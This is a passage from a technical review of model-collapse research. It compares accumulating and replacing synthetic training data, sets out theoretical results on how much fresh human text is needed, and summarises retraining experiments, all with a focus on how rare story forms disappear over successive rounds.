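Kazdan and colleagues also study a middle case, in which each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data, so that training doesn't take more computation every round. They compare it with replacement and full accumulation in five settings, from bell curves to fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models and pretraining small models on children's stories. In all five, the error falls between those of the other two regimes. It usually levels off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. They summarise the effect as "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation". According to Schaeffer and colleagues, nobody had proved a bound for this regime by 2025, so the evidence that the error levels off was experimental.

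Rare forms are considerably more likely to be lost when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated stories than when it trains on all of them. By round 10, only a tenth of the sample is human on average. If the first batch of 5,000 human stories included five copies of a rare form, a random sample of 5,000 from the 50,000 stories now in the pile has about a 59% chance of missing all five. A model trained on that sample has to learn the form from earlier models' versions of it, if there are any. The loss need not be permanent, since the human copies remain in the pile and the next sample may include them.

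A developer doesn't have to sample at random, though. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained image generators in this regime, and by the eighth round a randomly sampled training set was 12.5% real. They then picked images one at a time, always taking the one least similar to those already picked. On a dataset of faces, this raised the real fraction to 65%, though the method had no information about which images were real. The generated images had formed clusters, and the real ones lay further out.

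The same method might favour unusual human stories, as long as the similarity measure reflects plot and form. Using a measure that mostly reflects topic and wording would instead lead to a selection of stories about unusual subjects.

### What "collapse" leaves out

The argument over accumulation is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues sort their eight definitions of the term into three families: growing error on real data, changes in the distribution of a model's output, and less benefit from additional data. The linear-regression results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues belong to the first family, and those of Dohmatob and colleagues belong largely to the third. The disappearance of rare data belongs to the second.

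Researchers have disagreed about whether the same result counts as collapse. Sina Alemohammad's group trained an image generator under accumulation, and its error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The group considered this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. The disagreement continues, with Xie and Hu still writing in 2026 that a model in a self-consuming cycle ultimately collapses.

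Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They think a realistic study would let computing power and the amount and quality of data all increase, with synthetic text accumulating beside human text while the human share declines. They conclude that average error won't grow without limit.

This argument concerns pretraining, which uses web-scale data, and it's less convincing for smaller collections built for a purpose. A developer who wants stories in a particular style can discard last year's set and have a better model write a new one. BabiStories is a new version of TinyStories, written by a different model. When a new set replaces an old one that the model that wrote it learned from, that part of the training comes close to replacement, even if plenty of human fiction remains in the pretraining data.

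Schaeffer and colleagues are much less reassuring about rare data. They expect models to lose some of it, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also say that, to their knowledge, only definitions of collapse based on average error had been connected to assumptions about how data accumulate. The proofs that accumulation is safe therefore don't cover the disappearance of rare kinds of story. Shi and colleagues have since partly addressed this gap with image models. Over successive rounds, their models increasingly copied training images instead of producing new ones, both under replacement and under accumulation with fixed-size samples.

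Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image model on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the model eventually produced a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in the main ways, such as gender, but glasses and other accessories no longer seemed to appear. Error also rose under accumulation, but far more slowly than under replacement.

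The model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it rarely generated them on its own. A language model could plausibly do the same with plots, competently continuing a non-chronological story if someone supplies the opening, but almost never beginning one.

### A rare form in a growing collection

A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, can connect accumulation to the loss of rare stories, though it leaves out nearly everything about real training. Suppose a rare form has a constant survival ratio of 0.5, meaning every model writes it half as often as it occurs in that model's training data. The collection starts with one batch of human stories, and each round adds an equally large batch written by the newest model.

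Under accumulation, let $P_k$ be the form's share in the whole collection when it holds $k$ batches, and let $s$ be the survival ratio. The next model writes the form with a share of $sP_k$, so

$$P_{k+1} = P_k\,\frac{k+s}{k+1}$$

Under replacement, the share simply halves every round. As percentages of the original human share, the results are:

| Synthetic batches so far | Whole collection, accumulation | Newest batch, accumulation | Newest batch, replacement |
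|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 38% | 25% |
| 3 | 55% | 31% | 13% |
| 5 | 45% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 34% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 11% | 6% | practically 0 |

After five synthetic batches, the form keeps about 45% of its original share of the next model's training collection under accumulation, compared with about 3% under replacement. If 100 of 10,000 human stories have the form, the accumulated collection of 60,000 contains about 270 stories with it. But a model learns proportions, and the proportion has fallen from 1% to 0.45%.

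The remaining fraction keeps falling toward zero. For a ratio of 0.5, it is roughly 1.13 divided by the square root of the number of batches, so it would take over 12,000 batches to reach 1%. Each new batch changes the collection less than the one before, but the changes all go in the same direction and, like the sum $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$, add up without limit.

A collection can lose most of its unresolved endings while standard measures of average error barely change. Suppose that stories with such endings make up 1% of human stories, and that a model's only fault is to write them at 45% of the human rate. Its prediction error on human stories then rises by about 0.0025 nats (the usual unit of prediction error) per story. The small models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on children's stories under accumulation had errors of about 1.6 to 2.3 nats per token, or more than 300 nats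 for a story of 200 tokens, so the rise is less than one part in 100,000. Prediction error has no strict upper bound in this example, but after a million rounds the increase would still be under 0.06 nats per story. The squared error in the share of stories with unresolved endings can't exceed 0.0001, even if they vanish completely.

The numbers depend heavily on the survival ratio. After five synthetic batches, the collection keeps 86% of the original share at a ratio of 0.9 and 26% at 0.2. At a ratio of 1, the share stays the same, apart from chance. At a low temperature, the ratio falls as the form gets rarer, so a constant 0.5 may be too high in the long run. It could also be too low, since a model might pick up the form from other kinds of story. Training on a fixed-size sample doesn't change the averages in the table, because a random sample has on average the same shares as the collection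 it comes from.

Equal batches are perhaps the most doubtful assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some proofs of bounded error require that the supply of machine text not grow too fast. If each new batch is as large as everything before it, the form's share of the collection falls by a quarter every round, to 24% of its original value after five rounds and below 6% after ten, even though the developer deletes no human stories.

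## How much new human writing the theory asks for

Under accumulation, a form with a survival ratio below 1 keeps getting rarer, because no new human stories replace what the models lose. Adding new human text in every round can stop the decline, but theorists' answers on how much is needed range from one data point per round to most of the training data. These answers are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how machine text goes wrong and different definitions of preventing collapse.

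### One human data point per round

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) gives the lowest figure. It studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. Each model describes data by a fixed list of properties. Training by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, gives each property the same average in the model's output as in its training data. If the only property is whether a story ends unresolved, the model is a single number, the share of stories that do. When 10% of the training stories end unresolved, 10% of the model's stories will too, on average.

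In each round the model produces $M$ samples, $m$ more data points come from an outside source, and the next model learns from both. With no outside data, chance eventually fixes the share of open endings at 0% or 100%. A single human story per round prevents this, because even if the share reaches zero, a human story with an open ending will eventually bring the form back. The share then follows a stable long-run distribution, which is all "preventing collapse" means here. Simulations by Jangjoo and colleagues, including one with 50 model samples and one outside data point per round, matched the predicted distribution over ten million rounds.

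A stable distribution can still be bad for a rare form. For one form with human share $p$, and with $M$ much larger than $m$, their formula works out to a beta distribution with

$$\text{average} = p, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{2m+1}$$

Suppose 10% of human stories end unresolved and each round includes one human story. In the long run, the model writes unresolved endings less than 1% of the time in about 46% of rounds, and more than half of the time in about 5% of rounds. A form found in one in a thousand human stories is below a tenth of its human share in about 98% of rounds. But with 5,000 synthetic stories per round, swings this large would take thousands of rounds to develop.

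The number of synthetic stories doesn't appear in the variance, so the size of chance errors depends on the number of human stories and hardly at all on their proportion. To keep the 10% share typically within one percentage point of its true value, a developer needs about 450 human stories per round, whether the model writes 50,000 stories beside them or 50 million. For the one-in-a-thousand form, about 2,000 human stories keep the typical deviation to half its share.

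Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, reach a related result for accumulation. Under standard assumptions, models avoid collapse even as the human proportion falls to zero, as long as the amount of data per round grows at least very slowly with the number of rounds. They also construct artificial cases that break these assumptions, in which collapse comes arbitrarily quickly even though the same training method would learn the truth from human data alone.

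According to King's College London's press release on the exponential-family result, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), one outside data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that the benefit of outside data depends on the model and the data's source, and that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the classical statistics their analysis assumes. For fiction, a bigger restriction is the assumption that each model samples exactly from the distribution it learned. One human story per round can't make up for the steady losses that cautious sampling or selection by score can cause.

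### A human fraction that sets the speed

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, let both kinds of text pile up. Each round adds fresh human data and output from the newest model, with a fixed human fraction $a$, and the next model trains on everything so far. They don't restrict the theory to a particular type of model, but they make two assumptions:

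- **Learning rate.** A model trained on $n$ examples from any distribution in a broad class comes within a constant times $n^{-r}$ of that distribution.
- **Convex distance.** The distance to a mixture of distributions is at most the weighted average of the distances to its parts.

They then prove that after $t$ rounds

$$\text{distance to the human distribution} \;\le\; \text{constant}\times t^{-\min(r,\,a)}$$

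with an extra factor of $\log t$ when $r$ and $a$ are equal. As long as the human fraction exceeds $r$, learning keeps its normal speed. Below that threshold, learning still approaches the human distribution, but more slowly.

The human fraction $a$ becomes an exponent because each model learns partly from the averaged errors of earlier ones. In round $t$, the human part of the pile is correct, and the synthetic part, a fraction $1-a$, carries the average error of the earlier models. If the error falls like $t^{-c}$, its average over all earlier rounds is about $t^{-c}/(1-c)$, so the new error is about $t^{-c}(1-a)/(1-c)$. This equals $t^{-c}$ only if $c=a$. The synthetic text therefore keeps the error from falling faster than $t^{-a}$, and the learning method keeps it from falling faster than $t^{-r}$.

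In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, $r$ is 1/2, the usual rate for statistical estimates, so the threshold is reached when half the training data is human-written. Above that threshold, halving the error takes four times as many rounds, compared with 32 times as many at 20% human data and 1,024 times as many at 10%.

"Prevention" in this theorem means that the distance eventually goes to zero. This happens for any human fraction above zero, but it can take very long to protect a rare form. One distance the theorem covers is total variation, the largest difference between the shares two distributions give to any set of stories. A model could lack a one-in-a-thousand form entirely and still be only 0.001 away from human fiction. To guarantee the form at least half of its share, the distance must fall to 0.0005. If it starts at 0.1 and follows the bound exactly, this takes 40,000 rounds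 when the human fraction is above the threshold and about $10^{23}$ rounds when it is 10%. The bound is an upper limit, so a real chain could do far better, but the theorem alone guarantees little for rare forms when the human fraction is low.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. When they used only synthetic text after the start, the variety of short word sequences fell almost to zero. Adding 10% fresh human text per round maintained that variety, and prediction error on unseen human text kept falling. That share was enough to preserve variety of wording in this small test, which did not measure rare content.

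The learning-rate assumption, that a model's errors vanish as its data grow, matters most for fiction. The theorem also requires that the synthetic data come from exactly the distribution the model learned, and cautious sampling violates this. Wang and colleagues leave selection and editing of model output to future work, and they note that the theory doesn't directly cover likelihood-based training, which is how language models are trained.

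### Why some results ask for mostly human data

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, study linear regression with more parameters than examples and find that human data should usually get more than half of the weight. If the data were story ratings, each round would bring new human and machine ratings of the same stories, and the next model would learn from a weighted average of the two, with weight $w$ on the human ratings. Earlier ratings would no longer be available.

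The random error in a model's estimates then consists of the new human noise, scaled by $w$, and the machine part, scaled by $1-w$, which contains new noise plus the previous model's error. In the long run, relative to training on one round of human ratings alone, this error is

$$c(w) = \frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{w(2-w)}$$

When human ratings get 10% of the weight, the error is 4.3 times as large as with human ratings alone. The two errors are equal at a weight of one third, and the error is smallest at about 62%, where it is about 0.62 times as large as with human ratings alone. This best weight is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) had already reported for simpler settings with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. For ridge regression, a variant that penalises large parameters, Garg and colleagues prove in several settings that the best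 weight is at least one half.

The 62% is therefore the weight with the lowest error. Any weight above zero keeps the error finite, which many papers would count as preventing collapse. The machine ratings can help because they preserve information from older human ratings that the developer no longer has. This works only because their errors are random and partly cancel out, whereas errors from a steady preference for resolved endings would not.

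Of the papers compared here, only Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, build temperature into the theorem. Their model is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In every round, developers add synthetic outcomes sampled at temperature $T$ and fresh human outcomes in a fixed ratio. If the ratio is high enough, the model provably settles near an equilibrium. With perfect training, and with the rarest outcome close to its human probability $\delta$, their condition comes to roughly

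$$\frac{\text{human data}}{\text{synthetic data}} > \frac{2}{T\,\delta^2}$$

If the rarest kind of story makes up 1% of human fiction, the theory requires 20,000 human stories per synthetic story at a temperature of 1, and more at lower temperatures.

That much human text can't really be necessary. At a temperature of 1, with perfect training, the equation that Marchi and colleagues start from leads back to the human distribution at any ratio above zero. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the number is enormous because the proof has to be cautious. The result is still relevant to fiction, because the rarer the rarest kind of story is, the more human text the guarantee requires.

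### What keeps a rare form near its human share

None of these theorems states how much fresh human text keeps a rare form near its human share when every model writes the form too seldom. A short calculation, not taken from the papers, gives an estimate. Let a fraction $a$ of each training set be fresh human text, and let the newest model write the rest. (Xie and Hu describe the self-consuming loop with much the same kind of mixture.) Let $x_t$ be the form's share of the training set in round $t$, divided by its share in human fiction, and let $s$ be its survival ratio. The human part of the next training set contributes $a$. The model writes the form at $s x_t$ and fills the remaining fraction $1-a$, so

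$$x_{t+1} = a + (1-a)\,s\,x_t$$

The share stops changing when $x_{t+1}=x_t$, which gives the steady state

$$x = \frac{a}{1-(1-a)s}$$

As percentages of the form's human share, the results are:

| Fresh human text in each training set | Training set, $s=0.9$ | Training set, $s=0.5$ | Training set, $s=0.2$ | Model's own stories, $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 10% | 53% | 18% | 12% | 9% |
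| 20% | 71% | 33% | 24% | 17% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 82% | 98% | 90% | 85% | 45% |

Suppose 1% of human stories have the form, and each training set contains 2,000 fresh human stories and 8,000 written by the newest model. At a survival ratio of 0.5, the training set settles at 33 stories with the form instead of 100, about 20 from people and 13 from the model. The form's share falls to 60%, 44% and 38% of its human value in the first three rounds, then levels off near 33%. The fresh human stories keep the form from disappearing, but keeping it at 90% of its human share would require a training set that is about 82% fresh human text.

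If earlier data are kept and 20% of each new batch is still human-written, the collection reaches the same steady state, but far more slowly. Starting from one batch of human stories, the form's share of the collection is still 51% of its share in human writing after ten more batches, and 38% after a hundred.

The formula also explains most of the difference between the theorems. If the survival ratio is exactly 1, a form keeps 100% of its human share with any human fraction above zero. Jangjoo and colleagues assume a model that copies its data correctly on average, and Wang and colleagues assume one whose errors vanish as the data grow, so a little human text is enough in both cases. If the ratio is 0.5, one human story for every 5,000 synthetic ones would hold the form at about 0.04% of its human share.

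Treating the survival ratio as constant is a simplification, because at a low temperature the ratio falls as a form gets rarer. The equilibrium equation of Marchi and colleagues accounts for this. For the five choices of the woman who finds the letter, at a temperature of 0.7 and with half of each training set fresh human text, the equation gives the unjudged burning of the letter an equilibrium share of about 0.54% of the training set, down from 1%. The model itself writes it about 0.08% of the time. If only a fifth of the text is fresh, the choice settles at about 0.21% of the training set, nearly all of it from the human stories, which contribute 0.2%.

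The ratio could also be higher if a model learns a form partly from other kinds of story, or if newer models copy their data more faithfully than older ones. It may depend on how many examples of the form the model has seen, which is a reason to measure it at several shares.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, do something similar with image models and simple two-dimensional data. They train models for a single round on sets with different numbers of rare examples, then use the measured output to predict the chance of losing the rare group after six rounds. On the two-dimensional data, the predictions were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of model, and by about 16 points for the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round. Someone could apply the same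 approach to open endings without running a long chain for every mixture of human and synthetic stories.

Their results also raise a doubt about what such a ratio measures. They trained chains on small pictures of clothing and accessories, adding a quota of fresh real images in every round and noise to the synthetic ones. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Other items had changed enough to be labelled as bags, while the actual bags had become less distinct. Counts of unresolved endings could mislead in the same way if stories that merely break off replaced those that leave a problem open on purpose.

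### Choosing which human stories to add

The formula assumes that the fresh human text is a random sample of human fiction. If the developer instead picks stories so that the form is $b$ times as common in the fresh text as in human fiction generally, the steady state becomes

$$x = \frac{a\,b}{1-(1-a)s}$$

With 20% fresh text and a survival ratio of 0.5, tripling the form's share of the fresh text restores its full human share of the training set. In the collection of 10,000 stories, the form then appears in 60 of the 2,000 human stories instead of 20, and the model's 8,000 stories contribute another 40, for a total of 100. Replacing 40 of the human stories with stories in this form therefore raises the total more than increasing the number of human stories from 2,000 to 8,200, which would bring it to only 90.

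The difference is larger for what the model writes. At a survival ratio of 0.5, a model trained only on randomly chosen human stories still writes the form half as often as people do, so adding more human text with the same mix can't fix this. For the model to match the human share, the form must be twice as common in the training set as in human fiction. With 20% fresh text, that takes 120 stories with the form among the 2,000.

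Wang and colleagues prove that if the human data in every round come from a skewed distribution, the chain converges to that distribution instead of the true one. They mean this as a warning about unrepresentative data, but it also implies that a developer can steer a chain by choosing which human text goes in.

Oversampling shrinks the training set much more than it reduces the supply of human writing needed, since finding 60 examples of a 1% form means searching about 6,000 human stories. Old stories can supply some of the examples, because the formula doesn't depend on whether an earlier model trained on the human text, though repeating a few examples many times may teach a model to copy them. The developer also needs a good estimate of the survival ratio. If the estimate is 0.5 but the true ratio is 0.9, tripling the form in the fresh text raises its share of the training set to more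 than twice its share in human writing.

Oversampling also requires a label for the form, so it can't help with forms that nobody has thought to look for. Shi and colleagues picked training images that were unlike those already chosen, a method that needs no labels and might catch some of these forms. In their experiments, image models copied less from training sets that were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures on a logarithmic scale.

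## Experiments that retrain models on their own stories

These formulas' predictions depend mostly on the survival ratio, which nobody seems to have measured for a narrative feature over several rounds. The closest experiments, from 2023 and 2024, tracked wording, sentence structure or prediction error in models that were small even then.

### Six rounds on Reddit stories

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran the retraining chain most relevant to fiction. They started from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short prompts. Their training set has 272,600 stories averaging 389 tokens. The prompts average 30 tokens and usually contain no plot, so the writer decides what happens.

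They first fine-tuned OPT-350M, a base model from Meta with 350 million parameters, on the human stories. The result, model 1, generated a new story for each of the 272,600 prompts at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of OPT-350M on those stories alone to get model 2, and repeated this up to model 6. This regime, called replacement, is the harshest. They knew that developers would normally keep earlier data, but relied on an early claim by Shumailov's group that keeping it only softens the collapse. The main experiments on accumulation, in which earlier data is kept, came a year later.

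They measured variety in wording by dividing the number of distinct three-word sequences by the total number, in samples of a fixed size. For sentence structure, they used a program to parse each sentence into a tree that records which word depends on which, then averaged the distance between pairs of trees. For meaning, they converted each sentence into a list of numbers and averaged the distance between pairs of lists. All scores are percentages, and higher means more varied.

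| | Human stories | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Syntactic diversity | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Semantic diversity | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss in wording came in round 1, before any model had trained on synthetic stories. The score fell 26 points in that round and then about one point per round, ending 32 points below human stories in round 6. By contrast, only about a fifth of the loss in syntactic diversity came in round 1. Each round removed between 8% and 19% of the syntactic diversity that was left.

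A list of shares sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 would lose its rare entries faster each round. Wording didn't behave that way, perhaps because every new model started as a fresh copy of OPT-350M, whose pretraining could bring back phrases missing from the synthetic stories. There were still signs of sharpening, as perplexity fell from 14.1 in round 1 to 4.4 in round 2 and 2.7 in round 6. Guo and colleagues take this drop as a hint that models overfit to synthetic text and lose the tail of the distribution.

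Shared random seeds probably don't explain the decline. They caused the fastest losses that Liu and Han found, but that effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7.

Semantic diversity barely changed, and Guo and colleagues conclude that synthetic training data affect the diversity of form more than the diversity of content. They add that the sentences in a story fit together less and less well as the rounds go on. The prompts may account for some of the stability in semantic diversity, because every model wrote from human prompts in both training and testing, so people partly determined the range of subjects in every round. Diversity might have fallen more if the models had also invented the premises.

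None of these scores depends on what happens in a story. The woman with the letter could burn it, hide it or still be sitting in her car at the end, and the results would be the same as long as the sentences were equally varied. Shuffling the sentences of all the stories from one round into random order would leave the syntactic and semantic scores unchanged and barely affect the count of three-word sequences. The falling syntactic score does show that a property of style can erode round after round while the subject matter stays varied. Narrative form might erode in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does.

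Guo and colleagues also ran the chain on news summaries and scientific abstracts, and concluded that diversity declines fastest in stories, the most creative of the three tasks. Their results only partly support this. From round 1 to round 6, syntactic diversity fell by 54% for stories, 50% for news summaries and not at all for abstracts. However, the proportion of distinct three-word sequences fell by 13% for stories, 28% for news summaries and 39% for abstracts. The sampling temperature also differed between tasks (0.3 for summaries and 0.5 for abstracts), so the effect of creativity can't be separated from the effect of temperature.

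Researchers often end an abstract with a link to their code. After a few rounds, the models retrained on abstracts were adding one link after another, most of them presumably invented. Tidy closing scenes could spread through fiction in the same way, since they are also likely to appear near the end of a text.

### Adding fresh stories and filtering bad ones

Guo and colleagues tried two more realistic versions of the chain on the story task. In one, they set aside 60% of the human stories in six slices of 10% and added one slice in each round. The models wrote stories for the remaining 40%. New human stories made up a fifth of each training set, about 27,000 out of 136,000. This slowed the loss of variety in wording and syntax only slightly.

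The steady-state formula would also predict a modest benefit from fresh text if models write something far too seldom. With 20% fresh text, a form with a survival ratio of 0.5 settles at only a third of its human share. But variety of syntax isn't a share, so the prediction and the result can be compared only loosely. The experiment ran for six rounds at one mixture, which is too little to show whether the decline would have levelled off. Guo and colleagues suggest trying larger human proportions, although they expect their findings to hold.

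In the other version, they discarded the 20% of synthetic samples that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, then trained the next model on the rest. This made the decline considerably worse. Their explanation is that quality filters tend to favour common, less inventive samples.

That result gives some support from text to the argument about selection for quality. The filter was trained to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, not to judge stories, and it may well mark down the fragments, dialect and broken-off speech that are common in fiction. A filter that rated whole stories could have a larger or smaller effect on plot, depending on what it rewards.

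Six rounds of training on stories alone took about 700 hours of GPU time, which is a lot for an academic group. The model wrote weak fiction to begin with, and a far better one might lose less in the first round, so there is little reason to expect the exact numbers to hold for current systems.

### Children's stories under replacement and accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained every model from scratch to avoid the influence of pretraining. They trained small models with GPT-2 and Llama 2 architectures, ranging from 9 to 126 million parameters, for one pass through TinyStories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model trained either on that collection alone or on TinyStories plus every collection written so far. They scored each model by its prediction error, in nats per token, on stories held out from TinyStories. An error of 1.82 means the model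 typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 16%.

| Model | Sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulation | Round 4, replacement | Round 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not given |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not given |
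| Llama 2, 126M | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not given |

When each new collection of stories replaced the last, the error rose for every model. At a temperature of 0.3 it reached 9.85 by round 10, close to the 10.8 that a model would score by guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The same model's error rose by 8.04 at a temperature of 0.3 but by only 1.09 at a temperature of 1. This is fairly direct evidence that, under replacement, sampling at a low temperature does more damage than random variation in the samples. Enlarging the replacement collection each round, to match the size of the accumulated one, reduced the error in round 4 from 2.39 to 2.18, but the error still rose.

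Under accumulation, the error fell, whereas the proof for linear regression would suggest that it only levels off. One likely reason is extra training. By round 4 the collection is four times as large, so a single pass gives the model four times as many updates. In a check with a fifth of the data, accumulation lowered the error by 0.28 when the models trained for one pass and by 0.12 when they trained for three, as one would expect if the first model hadn't finished learning.

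The row for a temperature of 0.3 matters most for rare stories. Stories sampled at this temperature should contain very few unusual turns, and they made up three quarters of the collection in round 4. The error under accumulation was still 1.75, almost the same as with stories sampled at a temperature of 1.

A short calculation, not taken from the paper, explains why prediction error barely registers this. Suppose that a quarter of the training stories are original and that the model learns the whole mixture perfectly. It then gives every original story at least a quarter of the probability that a model trained only on originals would give it. For any single story, the error can rise by at most

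$$\ln 4 \approx 1.4 \text{ nats}$$

For a story of 200 tokens, that is 0.007 nats per token, too little to see in the table. The bound holds whatever the other three quarters contain, even 470 million tokens of the same story repeated. After 100 rounds the bound would still be only 0.023 nats per token. But a model that learned this mixture would write stories like the originals only about a quarter of the time in round 4 and 1% of the time in round 100. Low prediction error under accumulation therefore shows that the model can still predict the original stories, but not that it often writes stories like them.

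The original stories in this experiment are also not human, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. If we number the rounds as in the Reddit chain, this one starts at round 2, after the step that removed most of the varied wording in the Reddit chain. Any kind of story that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never wrote is missing from both the training data and the test, so being unable to write it doesn't lower a model's score.

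The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that when developers keep the first collection, later models don't drift far from it in prediction error, even if most of the added text has little variety. Whether the first collection was varied is a separate question. Its kindergarten vocabulary and simple plots leave little room for an unjudged choice. One sample from round 3 under accumulation ends with a boy and his mother living happily ever after. A sample from round 8 under replacement contains invented words and an argument that starts for no reason.

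### Different amounts of fresh data

Briesch and colleagues varied the supply of fresh data more systematically, but they used logic expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a computer can check, instead of stories. They built 10,000 expressions that all evaluate to true and trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on them from scratch. The model then wrote 10,000 new expressions at a temperature of 0.8, and they repeated the cycle for 50 rounds. They measured diversity as the number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, averaged over pairs and adjusted for length.

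Under replacement, Model 1 wrote about 20% fewer true expressions than its training data contained, but by round 6 every expression was true. Meanwhile, diversity fell steeply, and by round 39 the model wrote the same expression every time. Similarly, an editor of fiction who checked only whether each story was well made could see steady improvement while the collection became less varied.

The number of different expressions stayed stable at first, although diversity was already falling. That number began to drop around round 10, reached about 400 in round 15 and was below ten by round 21. Counting the distinct stories a model writes would probably reveal the loss of diversity just as late, since thousands of stories can have different names and settings but the same plot.

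Under accumulation, each round added new expressions to the existing pile, some from the model and some fresh from the original source. The fall in diversity over 50 rounds depended on the mixture:

| Fresh data in each new batch | Fall in diversity |
|---|---|
| None or 1% | about 36% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 25% | about 11% |

Adding 1% fresh data had no visible benefit, but 25% prevented more than two thirds of the loss. Briesch and colleagues conclude that fresh data can slow the decline but not stop it, and they expect every chain to reach zero diversity eventually. The runs don't establish that. Under the steady-state formula, diversity levels off above zero as long as fresh data keep arriving, and 50 rounds are too few to distinguish this from a slow decline to zero. They also ran most settings only once because of the cost.

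A smaller test, repeated five times, shows why relying on a single run is risky. Each run started with half true and half false expressions and went through ten rounds of replacement. One run quickly shifted to writing only true expressions, another quickly shifted to only false ones, one drifted slowly towards true, and two stayed balanced. With 10,000 expressions per round, random sampling alone would typically move the balance by about half a percentage point each time, too little to explain a complete takeover in ten rounds. More likely, small accidents of training tipped the balance, and sampling at 0.8 then amplified whichever kind was ahead.

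Both kinds were equally common at the start and equally easy to write, and the experimenters had no preference between them. Something similar could happen to two narrative conventions of equal standing, such as first-person and third-person narration. Experimenters would need several parallel chains to distinguish such an accident from a steady bias against one convention.

Results on natural language are less clear. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 rounds of training on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each round they added 4,000 texts to a growing pool, some synthetic and some newly written by people, and fine-tuned a new base model on 4,000 texts drawn from it. They picked each base model at random from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

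On a large collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one sixteenth of each new batch was synthetic. The losses grew at one eighth and one quarter, then levelled off at one half, so raising the share of fresh human text from a small amount to half of each batch gave almost no protection. In the logic experiment, by contrast, 10% and 25% of fresh data each brought a clear gain. The setups differ in so many ways that neither result shows how much human writing would be enough to prevent these losses in fiction.

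The choice of human texts mattered as much as the mixture. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity over the rounds, while another lost little of either. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided the data into 800 groups of texts and ran two chains on each. Groups with a wide vocabulary lost more diversity and quality, and higher-quality groups lost less. Longer texts were associated with a greater loss of quality, which is a little worrying for stories.

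They also found that human text from one domain had little influence on what the models wrote in another. If this holds for fiction, human news and encyclopedia text would do little to protect unusual stories, even in a training set written mostly by humans. Protecting those stories would require fresh human fiction, perhaps of a similar kind.

Kovač and colleagues came closest to measuring how a moral stance changes over rounds. They had a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rate the political lean of the generated texts. Depending on the lean of the human data, the initial bias strengthened, weakened or reversed over the rounds. But the average lean of a collection is a poor measure of ambiguity, because stories that take opposite sides can have the same average as stories that take no side.

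### Choosing surprising texts

The remedies so far require developers to know which texts humans wrote. Two groups have tried to avoid this requirement by using the model's own predictions.

Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, propose training on the texts that the current model finds least predictable. For a text of $m$ tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_m$, they define

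$$\text{surplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln q_i\right)$$

Surplexity is the usual perplexity, applied to a text being considered for the training set. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia passage has a surplexity of 1.6 and a scientific abstract has 44.5. Synthetic texts tend to score low because a model usually assigns high probability to its own output.

The researchers retrained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral) in chains of ten rounds. Each text combined 64 tokens from a human document with up to 64 that the model added. When Llama 2 trained only on synthetic text from the three sources combined, the variety of its wording fell by about 7.5%, and its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for everyday sentences fell by about 23%. As a remedy, the researchers picked the 1,000 texts with the highest surplexity in each round, regardless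 of origin.

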